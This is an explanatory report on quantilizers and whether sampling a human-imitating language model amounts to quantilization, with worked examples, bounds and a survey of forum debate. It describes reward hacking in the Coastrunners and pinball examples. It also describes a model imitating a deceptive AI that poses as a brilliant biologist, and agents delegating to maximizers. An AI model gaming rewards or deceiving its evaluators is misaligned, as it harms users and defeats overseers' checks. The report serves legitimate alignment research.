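# Is sampling from a human-like action distribution a form of quantilization?

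## Quantilizers, imitators and decoding: the terms explained

A quantilizer is a proposed artificial agent that picks at random from the top-ranked actions in a trusted set. A conventional agent would instead take the single best action it could find. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, and presented the paper at an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics in 2016. *Quantilization*, a topic entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

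Language models renewed interest in the idea. Developers train these models to predict what people write, and a program then samples output at random from the predictions. Some writers hold that this procedure is a quantilizer, or close to one, and that it is moderate for the same reason. Judging that claim requires knowing what a quantilizer guarantees and how a language model picks its next word.

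### What a quantilizer does

Taylor starts with the expected utility maximizer, the standard model of a rational agent. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest number on average. This causes problems when the function leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Milder versions have already occurred in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its score by circling around a single boost, never finishing the race.

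A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each available action. Usually this is how likely people are to take that action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples one of the remaining actions in proportion to its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore samples from the best tenth of the base distribution, measured by probability rather than by number of actions. This distinction matters because there may be millions of bizarre schemes that no person would try, and together they may have very little base probability.

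Write P(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then

Q(a) = P(a)/q for every action above the cut-off,

Q(a) = 0 for every action below the cut-off, and the action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. If several actions tie at the cut-off, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remainder among them in proportion to base probability. The rest of this report does not depend on which rule is used.

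Here is a small example with invented figures. A trading agent has four options, and its utility function counts only profit.

| Action | Base probability | Profit | Harm the function omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.600 | 5 | 0 |
| Research a firm and buy its shares | 0.199 | 10 | 0 |
| Place fake orders that crash the market | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 |

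A maximizer crashes the market every time. A 0.2-quantilizer keeps the best fifth of the probability, which consists of the crash (0.001) and the researched purchase (0.199), and multiplies both probabilities by five. It therefore buys the researched shares 99.5% of the time and causes a crash 0.5% of the time. The next table shows the results for other settings.

| q | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected hidden harm | Profit minus harm |
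|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy people) | 0.1% | 5.09 | 1 | 4.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 10.45 | 5 | 5.45 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 19.00 | 100 | −81 |
| 0.001 (same as maximizing) | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

In this example, a little selection does better than plain copying, but slightly more does worse. An operator who sees only the profit column can't tell where results start getting worse, because expected profit keeps rising all the way down. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, criticizes quantilization for giving the operator a setting that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, up to a failure that may be sudden. It also explains the method's appeal with an analogy. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a randomly picked apple is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't vouch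 for any particular apple.

### The cost bound and the density ratio

The quantilizer's main attraction is a guarantee that holds without any knowledge of what the utility function omits. Let c(a) be a hidden cost of action a, of any kind, so long as it is never negative. No action's probability rises by more than the factor 1/q. For actions above the cut-off this is immediate from the definition. For the action at the cut-off, note that it and everything above it hold at least q of the base probability between them, so the remainder it receives is at most P(a)/q. Hence

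expected cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most ten times that of an agent that draws from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof doesn't use the utility function or require a list of possible harms. It does assume that no action has a negative cost, because the inequality could fail for such an action.

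Satisficing means settling for any action that meets some minimum standard. An old worry is that a satisficing agent might meet its standard by building a maximizer and handing over the job. Taylor offers quantilization as a precise version of satisficing. MIRI replies to the worry that a quantilizer is unlikely to delegate in this way if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. By the bound, the probability of delegation is at most 1/q times the rate at which people would do it.

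Nothing in the argument is special to quantilizers. Take any rule for selecting actions, let S(a) be the probability it gives to action a, and define its density ratio t as the largest value of S(a)/P(a) over all actions. By the same steps, the rule's expected hidden cost is at most t times that of the base distribution. Nor can anyone tighten this without knowing more about the cost. Suppose the whole cost falls on the one action whose probability rises most: the expected cost then rises by exactly t. (The trading example has this form, with all the harm on the crash.)

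This gives a common scale for comparing very different methods. If a rule has density ratio t, its equivalent q is 1/t, which is the q of the quantilizer with the same worst-case guarantee. A rule that makes no action more than four times as likely as it is among people has an equivalent q of 0.25, whatever it selects for.

A rule that always returns the same action has a density ratio of one divided by that action's base probability, so the bound is weak if the action is rare, and there is no bound if the base distribution gives it zero probability. Carey points out that this affects many published methods, which blend imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. When actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero, so a method that settles on one action has no guarantee, however much weight it puts on resembling people. A quantilizer's guarantee therefore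 depends on its randomness.

Taylor's second result is that quantilizing gains the most utility for a given amount of risk, as measured by the density ratio. If the density ratio is fixed at t, no action may have more than t times its base probability. The agent then gains the most utility by raising the best action's probability to that limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This gives a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Any other allocation puts probability on a worse action while a better one is still below its limit, and moving that probability to the better action can only increase utility.

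Carey restates this as a guarantee about overall performance, which depends on how good or bad the hidden effects can be. Let U be the part of performance that the utility function measures, and suppose hidden effects lower the human demonstrators' performance by at most k on average. If hidden effects can only be harmful, a q-quantilizer achieves at least its expected U minus k/q, and for a suitable q no other strategy has a better floor. (The last column of the table above gives this floor for k = 1.) If hidden effects can be enormously good or enormously bad, only q = 1, plain imitation, keeps any guarantee. Great benefits may cancel great harms in the human average, and changing the proportions of actions may keep the harms and lose the benefits. If hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefit has none, the best floor comes from either imitation or outright maximization.

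### Where the base distribution comes from

All of this presupposes a base distribution that somebody trusts, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one is supposed to come from. Nobody can write down the probability of every action a sensible person might take. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn discusses the natural alternative, which is to train a generative model on the actions people take and use it as the base. Such a model is an imitator: it learns to predict what human demonstrators do, and can therefore produce more of the same. A language model before any tuning on preferences or rewards, usually called a base model, is an imitator of human writing. (The word "base" does double duty here, since a base model may or may not be a good base distribution.)

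A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Decoding is the rule for picking each token.

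The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

These products shrink quickly as passages get longer. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.00003, even though each token was the most likely choice.

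Two quantities from information theory help to explain what training aims at. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

It is zero when one outcome is certain, and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The human traders in the example have an entropy of about 0.96 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.39 for four actions. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another on average:

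KL(S‖P) = Σ S(x) ln (S(x)/P(x)).

It is zero only when the two agree.

Developers train a base model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the human text in the training set as probable as possible. This minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token people wrote. In expectation, that average equals the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence. A model that reached the minimum would give each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the writing it learned from. Training therefore aims to match human frequencies rather than to produce good writing. It penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people often write, but only lightly for spreading a little probability over things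 nobody writes, which is one reason to examine the model's improbable outputs separately.

KL divergence and the density ratio both measure departure from a base distribution. The KL divergence never exceeds ln t, and it equals ln(1/q) for a quantilizer whose cut-off falls exactly between two actions. But a small KL divergence does not imply a small density ratio. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely, which is the kind of change Taylor's guarantee limits. For example, an agent might crash the market 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for human traders, and otherwise keep the human proportions. Its KL divergence from the human traders is only about 0.014 nats, but its density ratio is 10 and its expected hidden harm is ten times theirs.

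### Temperature and greedy decoding

The plainest decoding rule draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Most systems also offer a temperature setting, T, which reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T), where the sum runs over all tokens y.

Dividing every score by T before the softmax has the same effect. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. A T below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a T above 1 flattens the distribution.

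The formula works for any set of options, including the four trades. At T = 0.5, the probability of choosing the index fund rises from 60% to 82%, the probability of the researched purchase falls from about 20% to 9%, and the chance of a crash drops to roughly two in a million. Entropy falls from 0.96 to 0.60 nats. At T = 2, the index fund's probability falls to 46%, entropy rises to 1.13 nats, and the chance of a crash rises to 1.9%, about nineteen times the rate among people. Expected profit at T = 0.5 is 5.00, slightly below the 5.09 that people earn. Lowering the temperature made the agent more predictable here but did not raise its expected profit, because the formula does not include profit.

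As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The most probable outcome of a distribution is its mode, so greedy decoding takes the mode at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5, while after B one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

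### How much, by what ordering, and from what base

Jermyn says a quantilizer consists of a base distribution, a fraction and an ordering over outputs. A decoding method has a counterpart to each, and these can vary independently, so a claim that a method "is" quantilization may be right about one part and wrong about another.

The density ratio measures how strongly a method selects, but not how it ranks actions. In the trading example, greedy decoding always buys the index fund, which gives it a density ratio of 1/0.6 and an equivalent q of 0.6. A 0.6-quantilizer that ranks by profit has the same worst-case guarantee, but it earns 6.82 on average where greedy decoding earns 5, and it causes a crash once in 600 trades where greedy decoding never does. If the hidden harm lay in the index fund instead (say, because too many traders already held it), greedy decoding would cause the full worst-case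 increase in expected harm, and the quantilizer would cause much less harm. These results differ because greedy decoding ranks actions by probability and the quantilizer ranks them by profit.

Whether the base distribution is human is a separate question that does not depend on the decoding rule. Suppose an imitator has learned the traders' habits imperfectly and crashes the market with probability 1%, where human traders do so with probability 0.1%. Its density ratio relative to people is 10 for the crash, before any selection. A 0.2-quantilizer that draws on this imitator crashes the market 5% of the time. That is five times the imitator's rate, as the theorem allows, and fifty times the human rate.

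## The view that sampling an imitator is already quantilization

The case for treating a language model as a quantilizer starts with Taylor herself. Section 3.1 of her paper, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports, already proposes a learned model of human actions as the base. For a given task, the base probability of an action is then

P(a) = P(a | a good person attempts the task).

MIRI expected a quantilizer with a human-like base distribution to behave like something between a person and a maximizer. The utility function would make it more useful than a digitized human, and the human-like base would keep its strategies fairly predictable.

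With q = 1, a quantilizer draws from the whole distribution, so its utility function makes no difference. Sampling an imitator at temperature 1 does the same thing, for complete texts as well as for single tokens. The density ratio relative to the model is 1, the lowest possible value. This is therefore quantilization, but almost by definition, because any sampler is a 1-quantilizer of its own distribution. Calling it quantilization is interesting only if the model's distribution is close to a human one that somebody has reason to trust.

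In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a page of brief comments on the Alignment Forum, Carey wrote that language models like GPT-3 can be modeled as quantilizers because they generate human-like text, though he thought the resulting guarantees were very weak. Jermyn considers the single-sample case and finds it "close to as safe as a human" but hardly more capable than one. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare among the things people do.

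### The robust reward problem

The strongest argument that q = 1 is the safest setting comes from *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 Alignment Forum post with the same framework as Carey's paper. This framework, the robust reward problem, adds a hidden reward I to the explicit reward U. The agent chooses a strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, without knowing I. It knows only the limit k on what hidden effects cost the human demonstrators, whose distribution is D:

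E_D[I] ≥ −k.

The aim is to find the strategy with the best worst-case performance over all I that satisfy this condition. The condition reflects the modest assumption that teachers may leave some failures out of the reward function but shouldn't often commit those failures themselves. Without some such assumption, no strategy can guarantee any minimum performance.

For plain imitation the proof takes one line. The strategy is D itself, so

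E_D[U + I] = E_D[U] + E_D[I] ≥ E_D[U] − k.

Nothing here limits how large I can be in either direction.

Any change to the proportions destroys this guarantee. Carey proves this by assigning a hidden harm to an action that the agent takes more often than people do and a hidden benefit to one that it takes less often, sized so that they cancel in the human average. In the trading example, a 0.2-quantilizer never buys the index fund, which people buy 60% of the time, and it buys researched shares 99.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for people. If the index fund has a hidden benefit of 1,667 and the researched shares have a hidden harm of 5,025, human traders break even on hidden effects, while the quantilizer loses 5,000 on average. Doubling both figures doubles the loss, so the loss has no upper limit. The same construction works against a 0.99-quantilizer, although it takes larger numbers.

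A theorem in Carey's paper covers a case between this one and Taylor's. Suppose no action has a hidden benefit I(a) greater than c. Then c − I(a) is never negative, so the 1/q bound applies to it, and rearranging gives the second row of this table.

| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | A quantilizer, with q depending on U and k | E_Q[U] − k/q |
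| At most c | A quantilizer, with q depending on U, k and c | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Imitation or maximization, whichever has the better floor | E_D[U] − k, or max U − c |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

The subtracted terms in the second row total 10k + 9c at q = 0.1, and the term in c disappears at q = 1. As c grows, the floor for every q below 1 falls without limit, so the second row approaches the last.

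Deciding which row applies requires a judgment about the world. For a fully general autonomous task, *When to use quantilization* suggests that the last row applies, because the demonstrated actions could have complex effects far into the future. It adds, as some consolation, that imitation is safe in theory even then. The drawback is that systems built to imitate human reasoning could become much faster than people without reasoning any better.

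### When selection beats imitation

Where hidden effects can only be harmful, some selection may be worthwhile. Moving from imitation to a q-quantilizer raises the average of U but lowers the guaranteed hidden reward by k(1/q − 1), so it improves the floor only if the gain in U exceeds that loss. In the trading example, a 0.2-quantilizer earns 5.36 more than people do, but its guaranteed hidden reward is 4k lower, so its floor is better than imitation's if k is below 1.34. A 0.8-quantilizer, which only stops holding cash, has a better floor than imitation for any k below 5.09.

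If U is the same for every action, selection gains nothing and imitation is best. If k is zero, the hidden loss is zero for every action people ever take, and the agent can safely maximize among those. With any positive k, maximization has the highest lower bound only if U keeps rising faster than 1/q as q shrinks. *When to use quantilization* dismisses that case as pathological. A quantilizer does best when fairly common actions are substantially better than average.

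The post lists four conditions for using one, and takes all but the last from Taylor:

- Performing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q must be enough for the task.
- The designers must have put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations.
- The system must not make enormous, unnoticed benefits rarer than they are among people.
- U must rise steeply enough to repay the departure from imitation.

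These problems are less serious for plain imitation, which leaves unnoticed benefits as common as they are in human behavior and doesn't need U. But plain imitation is only suitable if human-level performance is enough.

The author thought the question needed experiments, and Carey ran some. He gave agents recordings of human play and a misleading reward in three simulated tasks. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when its real task was to finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designers did not want. Conventional reinforcement learning agents exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better.

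Plain imitation was harder to beat. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly outperformed it with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task of the three where quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates these results. The test was small, with five training runs per method, and the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers. Still, the results give some support to the view that it is reasonable to stop at plain imitation instead of optimizing further.

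### From rarity to moderation

The argument from this theory to moderate behavior relies on people rarely taking extreme actions. MIRI gives the example of a system that must reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A maximizer might choose this plan if its utility function counted only cancer. Hardly any human researcher would, so the plan has a tiny base probability, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q.

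The table shows the highest probability a harmful act can reach, if it ranks above everything else by the utility function.

| Rule | Act that people take once in a million times | Act that people take once in a hundred times |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| q = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| Maximizer | Certain | Certain |

A quantilizer never takes an act that ranks below the cut-off. The argument is strong in the middle column and weak in the right-hand one, so it offers protection against bizarre acts but little against ordinary human vices. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. A brilliant solution that people find once in a million attempts turns up at most once in 100,000 draws from a 0.1-quantilizer.

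*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post linked in the comments on Jermyn's, makes a similar argument about agents. If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model given the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat. The author suggests using decision transformers to build agents that work like the generative model. Decision transformers learn to predict records of play, including the scores, much as GPT learns to predict text. The user then asks for play that goes with a high score.

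He expects an advantage because human behavior carries information that the score leaves out. If people never knock over vases in the recordings, the agent is unlikely to do so either, whatever it gets points for. But "a high score" can mean several things, so the post distinguishes three kinds of agent, and the trading example shows how much they differ.

A satisficer aims for one fixed score. If the target is a profit of 10, it always buys researched shares, which gives a density ratio of about 5, but if the target is 100, it always crashes the market.

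Conditioning an imitator on a score in, say, the top 5% of those on record gives exactly a 0.05-quantilizer, because conditioning on an event with probability q removes every action outside the event and divides the probability of the rest by q. This quantilizer buys researched shares 98% of the time and crashes the market 2% of the time.

An optimizer multiplies each action's base probability by e raised to the power of its reward. With profits as the rewards, the factor is about 22,000 for researched shares and more than 10⁴³ for a crash, so it crashes the market practically every time. The author is nervous about this design and most hopeful about the quantilizer. (The exponential rule is also the one that maximizes expected reward minus KL divergence from the imitator, so a penalty on average divergence doesn't prevent this result.)

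A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a language model's training text rarely comes with scores. This makes selection by score harder to set up, but it doesn't affect the q = 1 version of the view, which doesn't use scores.

### The premises

The argument for moderation has four premises: the imitator is faithful, its demonstrators are safe, it works in familiar situations, and any selection is light.

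Faithful imitation matters most for rare acts, but training enforces it least for them. An imitator can make a one-in-a-million act a hundred times too common with hardly any training penalty. An imitator can also fail harmlessly. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way a person would. If it learns to fill in grids by imitating people, it usually gets them wrong, and a quantilizer built on those attempts has the same problem. If one imitated attempt in a million is correct, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000 tries, even though the AI could have solved the puzzle directly.

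Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it imitates. Jermyn notes that a prompt describing a good person might produce someone who merely thinks of himself as good. One commenter on his post considers unsafe training data a more serious problem than the statistical downside of selection. Some tasks may have no safe demonstrations to copy. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests that people can plausibly demonstrate a safe baseline for tending a kitchen or running a company, but expresses less confidence that they can do so for managing a smart power grid.

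Familiarity is a separate requirement, because demonstrations provide little information about situations the demonstrators avoided. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* returns to the vase example. People keep away from the vase, so the recordings contain few examples of how to act right beside it, and an agent that strays too close may behave erratically. The author accepts that this is a problem but offers some weak evidence on the other side. The image generator DALL-E 2 still produced normal-looking pictures from gibberish, and GPT-3 tried to continue nonsense in a normal way.

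Selection can start light and accumulate when an agent keeps training on its own output, which is what "online" refers to in the post's title. Suppose such an agent finds a way to cheat for a huge score in one of 10,000 stored episodes. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, so a policy that always cheated would fail to predict the other 499, and the author expects cheating to spread slowly enough for people to intervene. The commenter objects that a capable model could learn from that one episode that much higher scores are possible and change its behavior at once. The author replies that the training procedure sets the target from the stored episodes and keeps retraining the model to match them. His post proposes experiments on how fast such behavior spreads but reports no results.

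Even if he is right about a single round, the factors multiply across rounds. Three rounds of selection at q = 0.1, each using the previous round's output as its base, can make a rare act a thousand times as common as it is among people. The post suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human recordings. The worst case after three rounds is then a factor of about 140, and it still grows roughly fivefold with each further round.

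## The view that the quantilizer guarantee is too weak to reassure

Carey allows that models like GPT-3 count as quantilizers but doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks their q is very low. He puts q at the probability that a person would write the prompt. The selection comes from the prompt, even when someone samples only one reply at temperature 1.

### The prompt as a selection rule

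Let the base distribution cover complete texts, each with the probability that people write it. Prompting a faithful imitator restricts it to texts that open with the prompt. If E is the set of those texts, then

P(x | E) = P(x)/P(E) for every text x in E,

P(x | E) = 0 for every other text.

As with conditioning on a high score, the density ratio is 1/P(E), so the equivalent q is P(E), as Carey claims. The ordering differs from a true quantilizer's because a text qualifies by its opening words rather than its usefulness.

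Prompts quickly become improbable as they get longer. A prompt of nine tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in a billion. The guarantee then allows an expected hidden cost up to a billion times the average for all human writing. The table applies this bound to the chance of getting a harmful text.

| Harmful share of all human text | Highest possible share after the prompt | Share if the prompt has no bearing on harm |
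|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Certain | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | Certain | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |

The guarantee rules nothing out unless harmful texts are rarer than the prompt itself. But the middle column is a worst case. By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | E) = P(harm) × P(E | harm)/P(E).

The fraction on the right is the share of harmful texts that open with the prompt, divided by the share of all texts that do. For a bread recipe, it is presumably no higher than one. But if the prompt asks how to poison a reservoir, half the texts that open with it are harmful, and one text in a million is harmful overall, then the prompt multiplies the rate of harmful texts by 500,000. Carey's q would be the same for both prompts if each had a probability of one in a billion.

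Irrelevant detail also lowers q. Mentioning the weather and the day of the week might make the bread request a thousand times rarer, which weakens the guarantee a thousandfold although the recipe is no more dangerous. So Carey is right about the theorem, but a low q of this kind matters only if harmful outputs are concentrated among those that fit the prompt. That is likely when a malicious user picks the prompt, or when an honest user's task is closely related to dangerous knowledge. It seems unlikely for most everyday requests.

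The strength of the guarantee also depends on which distribution the operator trusts. Jermyn's base is already conditional, since it consists of the actions of a good person attempting the task. If an operator trusts what people write after this particular prompt, that becomes the base, sampling has a density ratio of 1, and Carey's objection no longer applies. The factor 1/P(E) arises when the operator trusts human writing as a whole but samples from only a small part of it.

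A rare prompt causes a second problem, which concerns the imitator's accuracy. Let D be the KL divergence from human texts to the model's texts, averaged over everything people write. The texts in E contribute to D only in proportion to P(E), so

KL(people after the prompt ‖ model after the prompt) ≤ D/P(E).

If D is 0.01 nats and a prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, the ceiling for that prompt is ten million nats, which is too high to be useful. Models may respond sensibly to prompts that nobody has written before, but a low average training error doesn't guarantee it. This problem affects plain sampling as much as any other method.

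### From one sample to many

Jermyn's doubts in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* are mostly about attempts to make an imitator more capable than a typical person. The mildest is to change the prompt so that it describes a good and extremely capable person. Jermyn expects this to yield the upper end of human performance but also to raise the odds of bad outcomes. For example, the model might play a biologist whose very beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. He regards this as a general problem with giving people more capabilities, not one specific to AI.

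A stronger step is to quantilize, which he does in the simplest way, by drawing 1/q samples and returning the best. He sees two dangers. The first is a worse form of the one above: as q falls, the model can play biologists more capable than any now alive, or a living biologist on the best day of her career, and these are further and further from the people whose actions anyone had reason to trust. The second is that an improbable author need not be human. The model might play a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Jermyn says he is unsure how to avoid this. (*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) gives a related reason for concern, which is that good predictive models are reluctant to rule out simple behaviors.)

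The second danger is hard to avoid by ranking samples and choosing the best. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces a brilliant human research plan once in 100,000 samples and a deceptive AI's plan once in a million, and that the deceptive plan looks slightly better to whoever ranks them.

| q | Chance of the brilliant human plan | Chance of the deceptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
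| 0.001 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 0% | 100% |

Through most of this range, selection multiplies the chances of both plans by the same factor, so the odds stay at ten to one. An operator who selects hard enough to get the brilliant plan most of the time also gets the deceptive one about a tenth of the time. Selecting even harder makes things much worse. These results depend on the ranking, since an evaluator who recognized the deceptive plan and ranked it last would never receive it.

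Plain sampling is the case in the first row, where both plans are too rare to matter. Jermyn's trade-off therefore supports the view that a single sample is about as safe as a person, but it counts against the hope of combining that safety with abilities people rarely show.

Jermyn also objects to the computing power that quantilizing requires. Quantilizing gains log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, a measure of how narrowly the method selects, but takes 1/q samples. Ten bits require about a thousand samples, and twenty require about a million. He thinks that larger models with longer training would probably be a better use of the computing power. A developer might avoid the repeated sampling by training a model to quantilize directly, but an author discussing risk-averse AIs in the comments of the newsletter Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

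Taylor proposed a way to soften the trade-off, called targeted impact. As MIRI describes it, the quantilizer must have low impact only in a restricted domain that the designer specifies. Jermyn couldn't see how this helps, because it seemed to him to produce the same algorithm as before. He asked readers to explain, but none of the replies to his post do.

### What the replies change

One reply is that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. This seems right, since a 0.1-quantilizer can be far less risky than a maximizer, though it is riskier than the imitator it is built on. But the reply doesn't refute Jermyn's conclusion, because he was asking whether quantilizing improves on a generative model that someone already has.

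Another reply is that the statistical trade-off is fairly unimportant next to the danger of unsafe training data. If harmful acts occur at rate h in the base distribution, the quantilizer's rate is at most h/q, so reducing h a hundredfold with cleaner data offsets lowering q from 1 to 0.01. At q = 1, which is plain sampling, the bound is h, the lowest it can be for any q. Unsafe data is therefore the objection that applies most directly to plain sampling. The same reply suggests training a student model on the filtered outputs to reduce the computation needed, if someone had already solved the safety problem.

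Another commenter says that the guarantee relies on an upper limit to each action's hidden cost, and Jermyn agrees and doubts that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem does not quite require this, since single actions may be arbitrarily costly as long as the average cost under the base distribution is finite. But a related worry remains, because nobody can measure that average if rare disasters dominate it. An act that people take once in a billion times, with a cost of a trillion, adds 1,000 to the average, yet a record of a million human actions would most likely not include it.

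One suggestion is to keep training the generative model on its own output. An operator would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist, and the work the model produced in response would slowly improve. Jermyn allows that this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he doesn't find it very comforting because he can imagine a continuous path from the median human to a dangerous misaligned model.

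### Counting the bits

In a forum argument from 2021, itaibn0 (the author listed in LessWrong's entry on quantilization) goes further and dismisses quantilizers altogether. itaibn0 claims that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits for a q of 0.1 and 30 bits for a q of one in a billion. The proof shows that each can match the other to within a constant number of bits.

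The quantilizer can match the optimizer if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, so that any strategy of n bits has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. If q = 2^−(n+c), the best n-bit strategy has enough probability to fill the top q fraction by itself, so the quantilizer never picks anything that ranks below it.

For the other direction, suppose a pseudo-random generator produces a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^−n, so a list whose length is a small multiple of 2^n almost certainly contains one. Writing down its number takes about n bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy. An optimizer that can output that many bits can specify this strategy or a better one.

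itaibn0 adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally dissatisfied with that approach. If quantilization amounts to the same thing, it should disappoint them too.

Commenters object that this ignores the base distribution. Random motor commands make a coffee robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer that starts from them needs a very small q to achieve anything. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer built on an imitation of them draws only from the better half of their successes. One commenter describes the result as a human imitator plus a superintelligence that may output two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed. Two bits are enough to choose among four human attempts, and the superintelligence can't do much harm if all four are harmless.

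The equivalence also covers only success at the stated goal, not hidden harm. A short program may describe an act that no person would attempt, and an optimizer with a short output might choose it every time, but a quantilizer with a human base distribution takes that act at most 1/q times as often as people do.

Plain sampling supplies no bits, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Under Carey's reading, a one-in-a-billion prompt supplies 30 bits, but the user chooses them and may use nearly all of them to specify the text's topic.

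### Choosing a base, setting q and building successors

*Embedded Agency* applies the quantilizer's 1/q bound to error, meaning how far the utility function overestimates an action. If the average error under the trusted distribution is below c, a designer who accepts a risk level r can set q = c/r. But the paper asks how the designer would estimate c and choose r in practice. A designer who accepts r = 0.1 and believes c is 0.001 will choose q = 0.01. If c is really 0.01, the expected error can reach 1, ten times the intended limit.

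A plain sampler has q = 1, so its expected error is c, and an estimate that is off by 0.009 stays off by 0.009. The designer still needs to know that c is small, and therefore where to get a distribution that can be trusted. Even a perfect model of human behavior might not provide one. If it predicts one particular person in a fully described situation, it may put almost all the probability on a single act, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Developers could restore some variety by changing the circumstances slightly, for example by reordering the options the person sees, but the base distribution would then depend on which changes they made.

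The objection that operators will be tempted to lower q applies only to systems with an adjustable q. A plain sampler has none, although an operator can get a similar effect by asking it to imitate ever more capable authors. For some tasks, no value of q may work well. If every high-scoring action is also harmful, a large q gives mediocre results, and lowering it enough to improve them leads to harmful actions.

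*Embedded Agency* also doubts that quantilization will "tile", meaning that quantilizers will build further quantilizers. When such an agent improves itself or builds another agent, it has no special reason to keep the quantilizing step. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* is more hopeful, and says the key idea of quantilizing is that the agent isn't just as willing to rewrite itself as a maximizer. The two claims are compatible. A low base probability makes the agent unlikely to build a maximizer on any one occasion, but nothing pushes it toward building a quantilizer, and an agent that makes many successors has many chances to drift away from quantilizing.

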